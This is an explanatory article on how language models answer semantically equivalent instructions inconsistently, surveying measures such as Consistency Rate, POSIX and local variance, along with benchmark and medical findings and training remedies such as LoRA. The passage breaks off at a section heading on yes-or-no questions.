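# Inconsistent Responses of Language Models to Similar Instructions, and Training Methods That Reduce Them

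## What inconsistency across similar instructions is and why it matters

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text in response to text. Two people who want the same thing from a model rarely ask in the same words, and the model may give them answers that differ in substance. Researchers call this inconsistency across semantically equivalent instructions, or prompt sensitivity. A prompt is all the text the model receives before it replies.

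Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment*, give an example from GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of the time. In a piece of television dialogue, a mother grounds her daughter for a month, the daughter says "Whatever", and the mother asks if she wants to make it two, with the number underlined. One instruction tells GPT-4 to use its language skills to determine what the underlined number refers to, and another tells it to employ its knowledge to determine the referent of the highlighted number. The correct answer to both is months, but with one of the wordings GPT-4 repeats the number. Zhao and colleagues class this as a wrong answer type because the reply names no referent, which is a more basic failure than naming the wrong one.

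### Instructions, instances and training

An *instruction* is the text that tells the model what task to do. The material it applies to, such as a dialogue, is the input. An input together with its expected output makes an *instance*, so one instruction can serve thousands of instances. A *phrasing* is one wording of an instruction, and a *paraphrase* is a phrasing that a person or program made from another. A *template* is a reusable phrasing with slots for the instance, and it often fixes the format of the answer too. One template for judging whether a sentence follows from another reads "If {{premise}} is true, is it also true that {{hypothesis}}?", with double braces marking the slots. In question answering, the question both states the task and serves as the input, so studies there paraphrase whole questions.

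That template comes from *PromptSource* (Bach, Sanh and colleagues, 2022), a public collection of about 2,000 human-written templates for roughly 170 datasets. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) contains 1,616 language tasks, each with an expert-written definition and a pool of instances. Zhao and colleagues train and test on it. *PromptBench* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a Microsoft software library for evaluating language models. The name PromptBench first belonged to a narrower benchmark of 4,788 deliberately altered prompts, now called *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023).

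Two training terms, *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) and *LoRA*, come up constantly in work on remedies. A pretrained model has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). SFT continues that training on instructions paired with desired outputs, to make each successive token of those outputs more probable. Adjusting every weight in a large model this way takes a lot of computing resources. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices instead. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, with the width of 8 that Zhao and colleagues chose, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, so training adjusts about 66,000 numbers rather than 16.8 million.

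### Sampling, wording and formatting

A language model can give different replies to the same prompt. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* (2026) points out that a single different draw early on can change the rest of the answer, and that companies also update their models without users always being able to tell. *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling* (2026) reports that, across repeated sessions, ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave consistent answers to 93 to 95% of single-choice questions about an inherited blood disorder and 72 to 84% of multiple-choice questions.

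To measure how much wording changes a model's replies, researchers have to separate its effect from that of random sampling. They can turn sampling off so that the same prompt always yields the same reply, as *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does for 13 models. Or they can ask the identical question twice and use that level of agreement as the baseline. A study that does neither will attribute some chance differences to wording.

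A model's accuracy can also change when the words of a prompt stay the same and only the formatting differs, such as the separator between a label and its text, capitalization, spacing, or whether options are marked (A) or [A]. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a grammar that generates equivalent formats and tested ten of them on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 accuracy points, and the largest, with Llama-2-13B, was 76. Paraphrases often change formatting by accident. In one pair of paraphrases from Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, replacing only the final full stop with a colon raised the accuracy of the open model Nous-Hermes from 4% to 65%.

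### Same meaning, same answer

Faghih and colleagues write the requirement as f(x) = f(T(x)), where f is the model and T is any rewording that preserves the meaning of the prompt x. Nobody wants identical text for open-ended requests such as a poem, and even for factual questions, the content of the answer must stay the same but the wording can vary.

The formula f(x) = f(T(x)) leaves out the converse requirement that the answer must be free to change when the meaning changes. A model that replies "yes" to everything satisfies the formula perfectly, which is a practical danger in consistency training. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) starts from a model that reads chest X-rays and reverses 14.6% of its yes-or-no answers when the question is reworded. The paper trains a LoRA adapter with one term that rewards agreement between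 paraphrases and another that rewards correct answers, which prevents the model from collapsing into one fixed reply.

All of this assumes that we can tell when two phrasings mean the same thing, and paraphrasing programs change the meaning fairly often. When Mizrahi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase instructions, their human checker rejected 10% of the results on one benchmark and about 16% on another. Faghih and colleagues filtered their paraphrases with two automatic checks, and human annotators then agreed that the two questions had exactly the same meaning in 92 to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. In the remaining cases, a model may be right to answer the two questions differently.

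### Consistent is not the same as correct

A model can be consistent without being accurate, so consistency alone is a poor basis for choosing one. Faghih and colleagues tested models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and graded each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Llama-3.1-8B got different grades for different wordings of the same question only 4% of the time, but it got just 0.9% of the questions right because it declined to answer nearly all of them. GPT-4.1 got 38% right, though its grade varied with the wording on 30% of the questions.

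Accuracy is also a poor measure of consistency. If rewording a hundred questions makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same even though a fifth of the answers have changed. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the small model Qwen3-0.6B lost under five points when Faghih and colleagues took the majority result across wordings, yet the grade changed on 23% of the problems. GPT-4.1 lost 3.5 points, and the grade changed on only 5% of the problems. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found that paraphrasing changed 8 to 23% of the answers from four systems that answer questions about pathology slides, with no detectable effect on accuracy.

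In medicine, too, agreement between repeated answers is weak evidence that they are reliable. *Examiner stratification reveals clinically relevant variability in large language model answers* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each kept the core meaning of their replies when asked the same dental question again. The examiners still found clinically meaningful differences in how reliable those replies were.

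### What it costs users and evaluators

A user normally sees the answer to only one wording and has no sign that another wording would have produced a different answer. General advice about phrasing does not help much, because wording that works for one model can fail for a closely related one. Mizrahi and colleagues tested this on LMentry, a benchmark of simple word tasks such as writing a word without a given letter. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in the instruction lowered the score of Flan-T5-large, an open Google model, by 28 points on average, but raised the score of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46 points.

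Inconsistency is a problem for evaluators because most benchmarks use a single template for each task, so the score depends partly on that template. Mizrahi and colleagues tested four older OpenAI models on LMentry's original instructions and on paraphrases of them. Scores on the original instructions were higher than the estimated average over paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. For davinci, the oldest model, they were 21 points higher on average. There is no single "true" score, because a developer who will ship one carefully chosen template cares about performance with the best phrasing, while one who lets the public type freely cares about the average.

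An inflated score would do little harm if it inflated every model equally, but it does not. The full study by Mizrahi and colleagues covers 6.5 million instances, 20 models and 39 tasks; 16 open models make up the main experiment, and the four from OpenAI got a smaller one. To see whether the choice of template affects who wins, they treat each template as a judge that ranks the models, and compute Kendall's W:

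$$W = \frac{S}{S_{\max}}, \qquad S_{\max} = \frac{k^2 N(N^2-1)}{12}$$

S measures how widely the models' total ranks are spread. Each model's ranks are added up across all templates, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. S_max is the largest value S can reach with k templates and N models. W is 1 if every template ranks the models identically and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the ten LMentry tasks, and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 tasks from BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. In one BIG-bench Hard task, the model T0pp ranked first of 11 under one paraphrase and ninth under another.

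The T0pp example somewhat overstates the effect. Mizrahi and colleagues picked the two templates that disagreed most, out of well over a hundred for a typical task, and scored each template on only 100 instances, so some of the reshuffling must be noise. The W values are better evidence because they do not depend on picking a pair. Sclar and colleagues also found reversals from formatting alone. When one of Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a different format about 14% of the time.

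More recent results suggest that rankings are more stable. Faghih and colleagues find that accuracy on the original wording closely tracks average accuracy over paraphrases. They conclude that it remains a sound basis for comparing models overall, although models with similar scores occasionally swap places. The two studies most likely differ because they reworded different things. Mizrahi and colleagues changed the instruction, which all instances of a task share, so an unlucky phrasing lowers performance on all of them. Faghih and colleagues reworded each of hundreds of questions separately, so the effects largely cancel out. Their models also differ more in strength, which makes the ranking less likely to change.

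### The case of healthcare

Researchers warn that inconsistency is dangerous most often in medicine, where the evidence is uneven. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) tested five models (GPT-3.5, Llama 3, BioLlama3, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT) on MedMCQA, a large set of medical exam questions, with 100 samples per condition. One condition swapped medical terms for synonyms, such as "pyrexia" for "fever", and another rearranged the sentences. In the paper's worked example, a model correctly diagnoses chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in a 72-year-old smoker but answers pulmonary edema after the sentences are rearranged.

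Alkaeed's main result, a drop in accuracy from 98–99% to 94–95% under rearrangement, probably describes the response rate instead, which is the share of replies that are valid. The response rate fell from 98.1–99.4% to 93.2–94.8% across the five models, and the results table has no row for accuracy. ClinicalBERT and BioBERT are also built to encode text, not to write answers, so a 98 or 99% rate of valid replies is hard to interpret. Not every substitution preserves the meaning either. One of the paper's examples replaces "auscultation", the act of listening to the body, with "stethoscope". The study is fair evidence that rewording affects older models slightly, but weak evidence about how often it changes a diagnosis.

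Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, ran a much stronger test. They built 6,614 pairs of patient questions from Cochrane reviews, which pool the clinical trials of a treatment. One question in each pair has a positive slant ("Does X work for Y?") and the other a negative one ("Does X not work for Y?"). Eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered both questions from the same trial abstracts. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then classified each answer by the direction it gave for the medical outcome with the treatment: higher, lower, the same or uncertain.

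When the models got the identical positive question twice, their answers agreed 76.2% of the time. When the second question reversed the slant, agreement was 72.0%. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001) but only about four points, while 24% of pairs disagreed even with identical wording. Without that baseline, we would have attributed the full 28% disagreement to the slant. The effect grew when a simulated patient kept pressing the same view over four turns, with agreement falling from 78.4% to 70.7%. Some of those turns report a friend's good or bad experience, which adds new information as well as new wording, although it should not alter what the trials found.

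Yun and colleagues also compared the paired answers by embedding similarity, which scores how close two texts are in overall meaning. Reversing the slant changed that score by at most 0.03, even as more of the answers reached opposite conclusions. Alkaeed relies heavily on such scores but acknowledges that they can miss a negation or the stage of a disease.

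## Measuring agreement between responses

A model that gives one odd answer across ten phrasings and a model that gives ten different answers both break the rule that the same meaning should get the same answer. To tell them apart, researchers need a measure of degree. Zhao and colleagues start from a thought experiment. Take Q, the set of every possible wording of one question, pick two wordings at random, and let the model respond once to each. The model's consistency is the expected similarity of the two responses:

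$$\text{consistency} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{sim}(y, y')\right], \qquad y \sim Y(q), \quad y' \sim Y(q')$$

Here q and q′ are the two wordings, y and y′ are the responses to them, Y(q) is the model's probability distribution over responses to the wording q, and sim is a similarity between 0 and 1. Consistency under this definition depends on random sampling as well as wording. For example, a model that answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, regardless of wording, has a consistency of only 0.5.

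### Consistency Rate and Maximum Consistency Rate

Nobody can write down every wording, so Zhao and colleagues estimate consistency from a sample. They took 490 questions from Super-NaturalInstructions, with ten paraphrases of each, and compared the responses. The *Consistency Rate* (CR) is the share of response pairs that a judge calls the same. The *Maximum Consistency Rate* (MCR) is the share of responses that fall in the largest group of agreeing responses. For one question with n responses,

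$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{\text{number of agreeing pairs}}{n(n-1)/2}, \qquad \mathrm{MCR} = \frac{\text{size of the largest group}}{n}$$

and the reported figures are averages over all questions.

Suppose ten phrasings of a question get answer A seven times, B twice and C once. Ten responses make 45 pairs. The seven As contribute 21 agreeing pairs, the two Bs contribute one and the single C contributes none, so CR is 22/45, or 0.489. MCR is 7/10. Here is how the two measures treat that split and some others:

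| How ten responses split | CR | MCR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 and 1 | 0.800 | 0.9 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.533 | 0.7 |
| 7, 2 and 1 | 0.489 | 0.7 |
| 7 and three single answers | 0.467 | 0.7 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.444 | 0.5 |
| Ten different answers | 0 | 0.1 |

One odd response among ten lowers CR by 0.2, because it disagrees with the nine others, but lowers MCR by only 0.1. CR also depends on whether the minority responses agree with each other, which doesn't affect MCR. The two measures sometimes move in opposite directions. When Zhao and colleagues applied ordinary supervised fine-tuning to Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, its CR rose from 0.796 to 0.802 while its MCR fell from 0.859 to 0.849.

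The CR formula printed in the paper gives twice the correct value, because its sum counts each pair of responses twice (A with B, then B with A) but its divisor counts each pair once. The printed formula would give 44/45, or 0.978, for our example and 2 for a perfectly consistent model.

The paper's reported results don't match its printed formula for CR, which counts each pair twice. GPT-4 has an MCR of 0.869, so its largest group averages 8.69 responses out of ten. Groups of that size contain at least 33 of the 45 pairs on average, so CR would be at least 0.74 if each pair counts once and at least 1.49 under the printed formula. The reported CR is 0.830, so the paper's calculations must have counted each pair once. A reimplementation needs to sum over unordered pairs to match them.

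### The judge behind the numbers

Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge whether two responses agree. They considered embedding similarity, but embeddings have known limitations and language models match human intent more closely on such comparisons. GPT-4 receives the question, one answer and a second answer as the reference, and must reply "same" or "contradicted". When the task has a fixed set of answers, the two must match exactly. For open-ended tasks such as writing a title or a summary, GPT-4 checks that the answer is the kind of text the task calls for and that the two answers have a similar meaning.

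The judge has to label two responses as either the same or contradictory, but two good titles for the same article may stress different things without contradicting each other. The judge can also find that A is the same as B and B is the same as C, but that A contradicts C. CR is still well defined in that case, but MCR is not, because it assumes that responses fall into non-overlapping groups, and the paper gives no rule for forming them.

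A judge is also a language model following an instruction, so its verdicts may depend on how someone worded that instruction. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with five judge models, 12 datasets and five wordings of each judging prompt. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

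P_o is the observed share of agreeing pairs, and P_e is the share expected if verdicts were random but kept the same overall frequencies. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. When the judges got an identical prompt five times, kappa was 0.89. When the wording changed, it fell to an average of 0.40 in the main results table, though the text gives 0.24. Human annotators given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

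Two of the judging tasks resemble the one Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4. Kappa averaged 0.39 for rating how well a text matches the content of a reference, and 0.47 for rating an answer's correctness against a known answer. Both tasks used a five-point scale, on which exact agreement is harder than with only two possible verdicts. But judgments with two possible verdicts can look more reliable than they are, because many matches happen by chance. In the same study, yes-or-no judges gave identical verdicts more often than the others (32% against 14%), but their kappa was lower (0.21 against 0.28).

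CR is still useful for comparing models within a study. A study normally applies one judging prompt to every model, so a lenient or strict prompt should shift all the scores in roughly the same direction. A difference between two models in one study is therefore more trustworthy than a CR of 0.83 on its own or a comparison of CRs from studies with different judges. Subasic and colleagues recommend combining verdicts from several wordings of the judging prompt. Their selective version kept 86% of the benefit of using all five wordings, and it needed about twice the computation of a single wording instead of five times.

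### Agreement on classification tasks

Classification tasks need no judge, because two answers agree when they are the same label. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, compute how probable the model finds each allowed label under each template and take the most probable one as its answer. If V templates produce label c a total of n_c times, the *observed agreement* for that instance is

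$$P = \frac{1}{V(V-1)} \sum_{c} n_c (n_c - 1)$$

This is the chance that two different templates, picked at random, lead to the same label, so it equals the pairwise CR. A label with n_c votes accounts for n_c(n_c − 1)/2 agreeing pairs out of V(V − 1)/2, and the factors of 1/2 cancel in the ratio. With seven As, two Bs and one C, the sum of n_c(n_c − 1) is 42 + 2 + 0 = 44 and V(V − 1) is 90, which again gives 44/90 = 0.489.

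The lowest possible observed agreement depends on the number of labels. With ten templates and two labels, the worst split is five and five, which gives an agreement of 0.444. With three labels, the minimum is 0.267. A score of 0.5 is therefore close to the maximum possible inconsistency on a yes-or-no task but indicates less inconsistency on a task with many labels. Averages over tasks with different numbers of labels hide this difference.

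Kappa was designed to correct for chance agreement, but Hejabi and colleagues leave it out because it gives odd results when one label dominates. If a model says "no" 95% of the time and 92% of response pairs agree, chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement. Kappa is then only 0.16, which suggests the model is erratic even though it rarely changes its answer.

A cruder alternative is to count the distinct answers per question. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that, on average across models, 70 to 85% of benchmark questions got a single answer across all their paraphrases, and the rest got two, three or four. The count is easy to understand, but it is the same for a nine-to-one split as for a five-to-five split.

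High agreement may only mean that a model gives the same answer to everything, so Hejabi and colleagues report F1 alongside it. For a yes-or-no task, F1 combines precision (the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of true "yes" cases it finds). In WiC, one of their datasets, the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, reached 85% agreement on WiC across ten templates, but its mean F1 was only 11 out of 100. More than half of the templates agreed on a label for 99.6% of the validation examples, and those majority labels had an F1 of 1.2.

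The F1 of 1.2 is probably so low because the model outputs "no" almost every time. It therefore misses nearly all the true "yes" cases, which ruins F1, but still gets the "no" cases right. By agreement alone, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct looks more consistent on WiC than on COPA, a test of cause and effect, where agreement was 82% and F1 was also 82.

### Comparing scores across phrasings

When correct answers are available, a researcher can score the model on each phrasing and measure how much the scores vary. The *best-to-worst gap* is the highest score minus the lowest. It is easy to interpret because it is how much the score drops if a developer picks the worst phrasing instead of the best. But it uses only two of the scores. Testing more phrasings can also widen the gap but never narrow it, so gaps from a study with five phrasings and a study with a hundred are not comparable.

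Hejabi and colleagues instead use the standard deviation of F1 across templates, since it is less sensitive to outliers. *RoParQ* (2025) likewise bases its XParaCon score on the standard deviation of accuracy across three paraphrases. On WiC, the standard deviation for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was 17.5 points, larger than the mean of 11. A few templates must therefore have led the model to answer "yes" far more often than the others. The agreement figure of 85% does not show this difference.

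Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024) object in *POSIX* to any measure based on accuracy alone. If one model gives the same wrong answer to 20 phrasings and another gives 20 different wrong answers, both score zero on every phrasing. The gap and the standard deviation are therefore zero for both, although the second model is about as inconsistent as a model can be.

### POSIX and response probabilities

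Chatterjee and colleagues propose an index, POSIX, that looks beneath the responses to the probabilities the model assigns them. If two prompts mean the same thing, a given response should be about equally probable after either. For a set of N prompts with the same intent, let y_j be the model's response to prompt x_j and L_j its length in tokens. The sensitivity of the model on this set is

$$\psi = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{\left| \log P(y_j \mid x_i) - \log P(y_j \mid x_j) \right|}{L_j}$$

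Each term compares the model's probability of a response after its original prompt with the probability of the same response after another prompt in the set. Subtracting the logarithms compares the two probabilities by their ratio, the absolute value ignores which is larger, and dividing by L_j keeps long responses from dominating. POSIX is the average of ψ over all the prompt sets in a dataset. It is zero when rewording has no effect on the probabilities, and it has no upper limit.

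POSIX can detect instability even when the responses are identical. Suppose a model answers two phrasings with the single token "Yes", with probability 0.9 after the first and 0.6 after the second. CR is 1, the maximum, while POSIX is |ln(0.6/0.9)|, or 0.405. The model is closer to giving a different answer after the second phrasing, and a third phrasing might change the answer.

The scores are easier to interpret when converted back to ratios. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, Llama-2-7B scored 0.16 across paraphrases and 1.12 across templates. If the logarithms are natural, paraphrasing typically changed the probability of a response by a factor of about 1.2 per token, and changing the template by a factor of about 3. Chatterjee and colleagues generated five tokens per response on MMLU, although the answer is normally a single letter, so some of the effect of templates may come from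 the text around the letter.

In the paper's tests, POSIX rose with the number of distinct responses, with how evenly the responses were spread, and with how much the model's confidence in the same response varied. It fell as the responses became more similar in meaning. For three of these four comparisons, however, the paper plots averages over groups of prompt sets, so the plots don't show how far individual cases fall from the trend. POSIX also depends on exact wording. Two responses that say the same thing in different words can have very different probabilities, so on open-ended tasks POSIX may penalize variety that a judge would accept.

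The measure also takes a lot of computation, since the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of phrasings. Chatterjee and colleagues used 21 prompts per set, which takes 420 comparisons. The measure works only with models for which researchers can look up the probability of any chosen text. All the models Chatterjee and colleagues tested have open weights.

### Sensitivity and consistency for classifiers

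Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, propose two measures for developers who build a classifier out of a language model. They rephrase the instruction until they have 30 versions, run every input through all of them, and record how often each class comes out. *Sensitivity* is the entropy of those frequencies divided by its largest possible value:

$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{\ln C} \sum_{c=1}^{C} p(c \mid x) \ln p(c \mid x)$$

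C is the number of classes and p(c | x) is the share of phrasings that put input x in class c. Sensitivity is 0 if every phrasing leads to the same class and 1 if all C classes are equally common. If the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, sensitivity is 0.73 with three classes and 0.45 with six.

Their second measure, confusingly named *consistency*, compares how rephrasing affects two different inputs that belong to the same true class. It is 1 minus the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of frequencies. If one input gets 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the other gets 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the differences add up to 0.6, so the distance is 0.3 and consistency is 0.7. Low consistency suggests that the problem is the model and not the prompt, because the same rephrasing causes different mistakes on similar inputs.

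Errica and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.03) between sensitivity and consistency after excluding cases where sensitivity was below 0.05. When Llama-3-70B classified research papers into seven fields, its answers hardly changed with the wording (sensitivity 0.04), but its consistency was 0.48 and many of its answers were wrong (F1 of 0.63 out of 1). High consistency doesn't guarantee quality either. A model that always picks the same class has a consistency near 1, and so does one that picks classes at random, because it picks each class about equally often for every input.

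Measuring sensitivity helps find faults in an instruction. When Errica and colleagues ranked questions from TREC, a dataset of questions classified by answer type, the ten on which Llama-3-70B was most sensitive all asked for a date. The intended class was "Number", but the instruction did not mention dates. After they added a sentence assigning dates to that class, sensitivity for "When did the Hindenberg crash?" fell from 0.67 to 0.08. Across the ten questions, the share of phrasings that led to the right class rose from 51% to 86%. The model was unstable here because the task was ambiguous, and consistency training could not have taught it which class the developer intended.

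The measures so far make different demands on the researcher:

| Measure | What it takes from the model | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CR and MCR | Responses of any kind, which a judge then compares | Not needed |
| Observed agreement | Labels from a fixed set | Not needed |
| Best-to-worst gap, standard deviation | A score for each phrasing over a whole dataset | Needed |
| POSIX | The probability of any chosen response after any prompt | Not needed |
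| Sensitivity (Errica and colleagues) | Labels from a fixed set | Not needed |
| Consistency (Errica and colleagues) | Labels from a fixed set | Needed, to group inputs by true class |

### Variation across a dataset and within an instance

The best-to-worst gap compares averages over a whole dataset, and averages can hide a great deal. Suppose a dataset has two instances, and each of two templates solves a different one:

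| | Instance 1 | Instance 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Template A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Template B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gap between templates | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both templates score 50%, so the gap between their dataset scores is 0, but whether the model gets any given instance right depends entirely on the template. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Potsdam, calls variation in the dataset score global and variation on individual instances local. A user who asks one question once is exposed to local variation.

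To measure it, Sadrieh fixes an instance, computes the variance of its score across templates, and then averages over instances. With k templates, m instances and s_{j,l} for the score of instance j under template l, the *local variance* is

$$\mathrm{LV} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{1}{k} \sum_{l=1}^{k} \left(s_{j,l} - \bar{s}_j\right)^2$$

where s̄_j is the instance's average score. The thesis computes this for each dataset and averages the results. If scores are simply right or wrong and a share p of the templates gets the instance right, its variance is p(1 − p). That is 0.21 for seven out of ten, and at most 0.25. It is closely related to pairwise agreement: with many templates, the share of pairs in which one template is right and the other wrong is about twice the local variance. Unlike CR, though, local variance needs correct answers, and it treats all wrong answers as equal.

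An instance that the model fails under every template has zero variance, so a model that always fails looks perfectly stable. Sadrieh therefore also reports *conditional local variance*, which covers only instances the model gets right under at least one template. If a model gets two of three instances wrong under every template and the third right under half of them, its local variance is 0.083 and its conditional local variance is 0.25.

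To decide whether generated text is correct, Sadrieh scores each answer with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1, and sets the threshold at 0.375. Raising the threshold increases the conditional variance for every training method in the thesis, because it excludes instances that score poorly throughout, but it does not change which methods do best.

To relate local to global variation, Sadrieh compares two gaps. The local span is the difference between an instance's best and worst score across templates, averaged over instances. The global span is the usual best-to-worst gap for the dataset. The global span can never be the larger one, because no single template can beat the best template for each instance. The *interaction fraction* is the part of the local span that the global span leaves unexplained:

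$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{global span}}{\text{local span}}$$

It is 0 if one template is best and another is worst on every instance, and 1 in the two-by-two example above.

Sadrieh measured this fraction on 11 datasets that the models had not trained on, using two Llama and two Qwen models after various kinds of fine-tuning. The average was 54%, so the gap between a dataset's best and worst template was typically less than half the gap on a single instance. The fraction exceeded 70% on WiC and on all three rounds of ANLI, a hard test of whether one sentence follows from another. On HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a passage, it was 15%, because a few templates did badly on nearly every instance. The fraction was smaller for the larger model in each family, at 53% versus 57% for Llama and 41% versus 66% for Qwen.

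The exact percentages depend partly on how many templates a dataset has. With right-or-wrong scoring, an instance gets the maximum span of 1 if even one template's result differs from the rest. ANLI has 15 templates that could differ, while HellaSwag has five. The number of templates doesn't explain everything, because CB, another dataset of sentence pairs, also has 15 but its interaction fraction averages only 34%. The thesis's phrase "54% of the variability" is also loose, since the interaction fraction is a ratio of ranges and not a share of variance.

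Faghih and colleagues found that paraphrasing changes the grades on individual questions far more than it changes overall accuracy, but some of these changes are between a wrong answer and no answer. For GPT-3.5 on SimpleQA, the majority grade across paraphrases differed from the grade on the original wording for 22% of questions. The model was right on 9% of questions with the original wording and 7% by majority grade, so at most 16% of questions could have changed to or from a right answer. The remaining changes, on at least 6% of questions, must have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

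They also measure the reliability gap, which is the number of questions a model gets right under at least one wording minus the number it gets right under all of them. Instruction-following benchmarks use a similar all-or-nothing count called reliable@k. Each extra wording can widen the gap, since it gives the model another chance to get a question right and another chance to get it wrong.

If most of the variation is local, a better template will not remove it, because a template that fixes one instance breaks another. Sadrieh concludes that a remedy has to change how the model handles individual instances, and uses conditional local variance as the main measure for comparing training methods.

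## How large the inconsistency is and where it comes from

Early studies of prompt sensitivity reported very large gaps, such as the 76 points that Sclar and colleagues found between two formats of the same prompt. Cao and colleagues (2024) varied the wording instead. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) says that their benchmark, RobustAlpacaEval, has ten paraphrases of each query, written by GPT-4 and reviewed by people. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with its worst prompts and 45.48 points higher with its best. Sadrieh, who reports these figures, adds that scores varied more across prompts for the 70B version of Llama-2-chat (standard deviation 0.156) than for the 7B version (0.133), even though the larger model had a better average score.

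The 76-point and 45-point gaps measure different things. For the 76-point gap, Sclar and colleagues applied each format to a whole task. In RobustAlpacaEval, each query has its own paraphrases and no wording is shared across the benchmark, so the 45-point gap most likely combines the results of each query's best and worst wordings. That makes it closer to a local span than a global one, and local spans are normally larger.

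### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies still find that wording affects scores, but usually by only a few points, and some of the largest differences come from small test sets. In *RCScore*, Jang, Ahn and Shin (2025) tested ten open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families on mathematics and science problems. They changed only the grammar of the instruction before each problem, writing it as a statement, a question, a command, or an exclamation such as "How important it is to solve the problem step by step!" The largest shift in accuracy was 16.7 points, for Qwen 2.5-72B on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition.

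The AIME set has 30 problems, so 16.7 points is five problems. Jang and colleagues got this figure with random sampling at a temperature of 1.0, so some answers would have changed even between two runs of the same prompt. When the model always took the most probable token, the gap fell to 6.7 points, or two problems.

A gap of this size can easily be noise, as *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) illustrates. Ku tested eight reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, on questions from the American law school admission test. Each model got three prompts: a bare question, a prompt that assigned an expert role and a step-by-step method, and an instruction to reply with only one letter. On an official test of 77 questions, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 scored 53%, 60% and 70%. On 1,037 questions from ten other tests, the same model scored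 63%, 62% and 63%.

The accuracy of the strongest models in Ku's study barely changed with the prompt, even though the three prompts differed by much more than a paraphrase. On the 1,037 questions, GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. Total accuracy normally hides changes on individual questions, but GPT-5 got at most 1.4% of the questions wrong under any prompt, so at most 2.8% can have switched between right and wrong from one prompt to another.

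This evidence comes from questions that are easy for GPT-5, and wording could matter more on a harder test. It also doesn't show that the chain of thought makes the models stable. Ku switched off the thinking phase in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which lowered accuracy by up to 8 points, but that experiment didn't measure sensitivity to the prompt.

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, found larger effects in 23 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They rewrote test questions by substituting synonyms or by rearranging sentences while keeping the words. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 points on average and rearrangement by 1.64. GPT-5-mini lost 9.3 and 1.8 points, respectively. On open-ended clinical questions, which another model graded out of 50 points per case, GPT-5-mini lost 2.1 points with synonyms and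 1.6 with rearrangement, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 0.1 and 1.1.

The synonym figure probably overstates the effect of harmless rewording, because the rewriting also changed the answer options. In one of the paper's examples, a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities" and "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". These are names of theories, so a psychology student would also have trouble with the new versions. The 1.64 points for rearrangement are a better estimate of the effect of harmless rewording.

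Kostić and colleagues also conclude that larger models are not reliably more robust. The smallest models make this comparison difficult. Substituting synonyms lowered Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy by only 0.9 points, but its accuracy started at 25.7%, about what guessing achieves with four options, so it could hardly fall further.

### Yes-or-no questions

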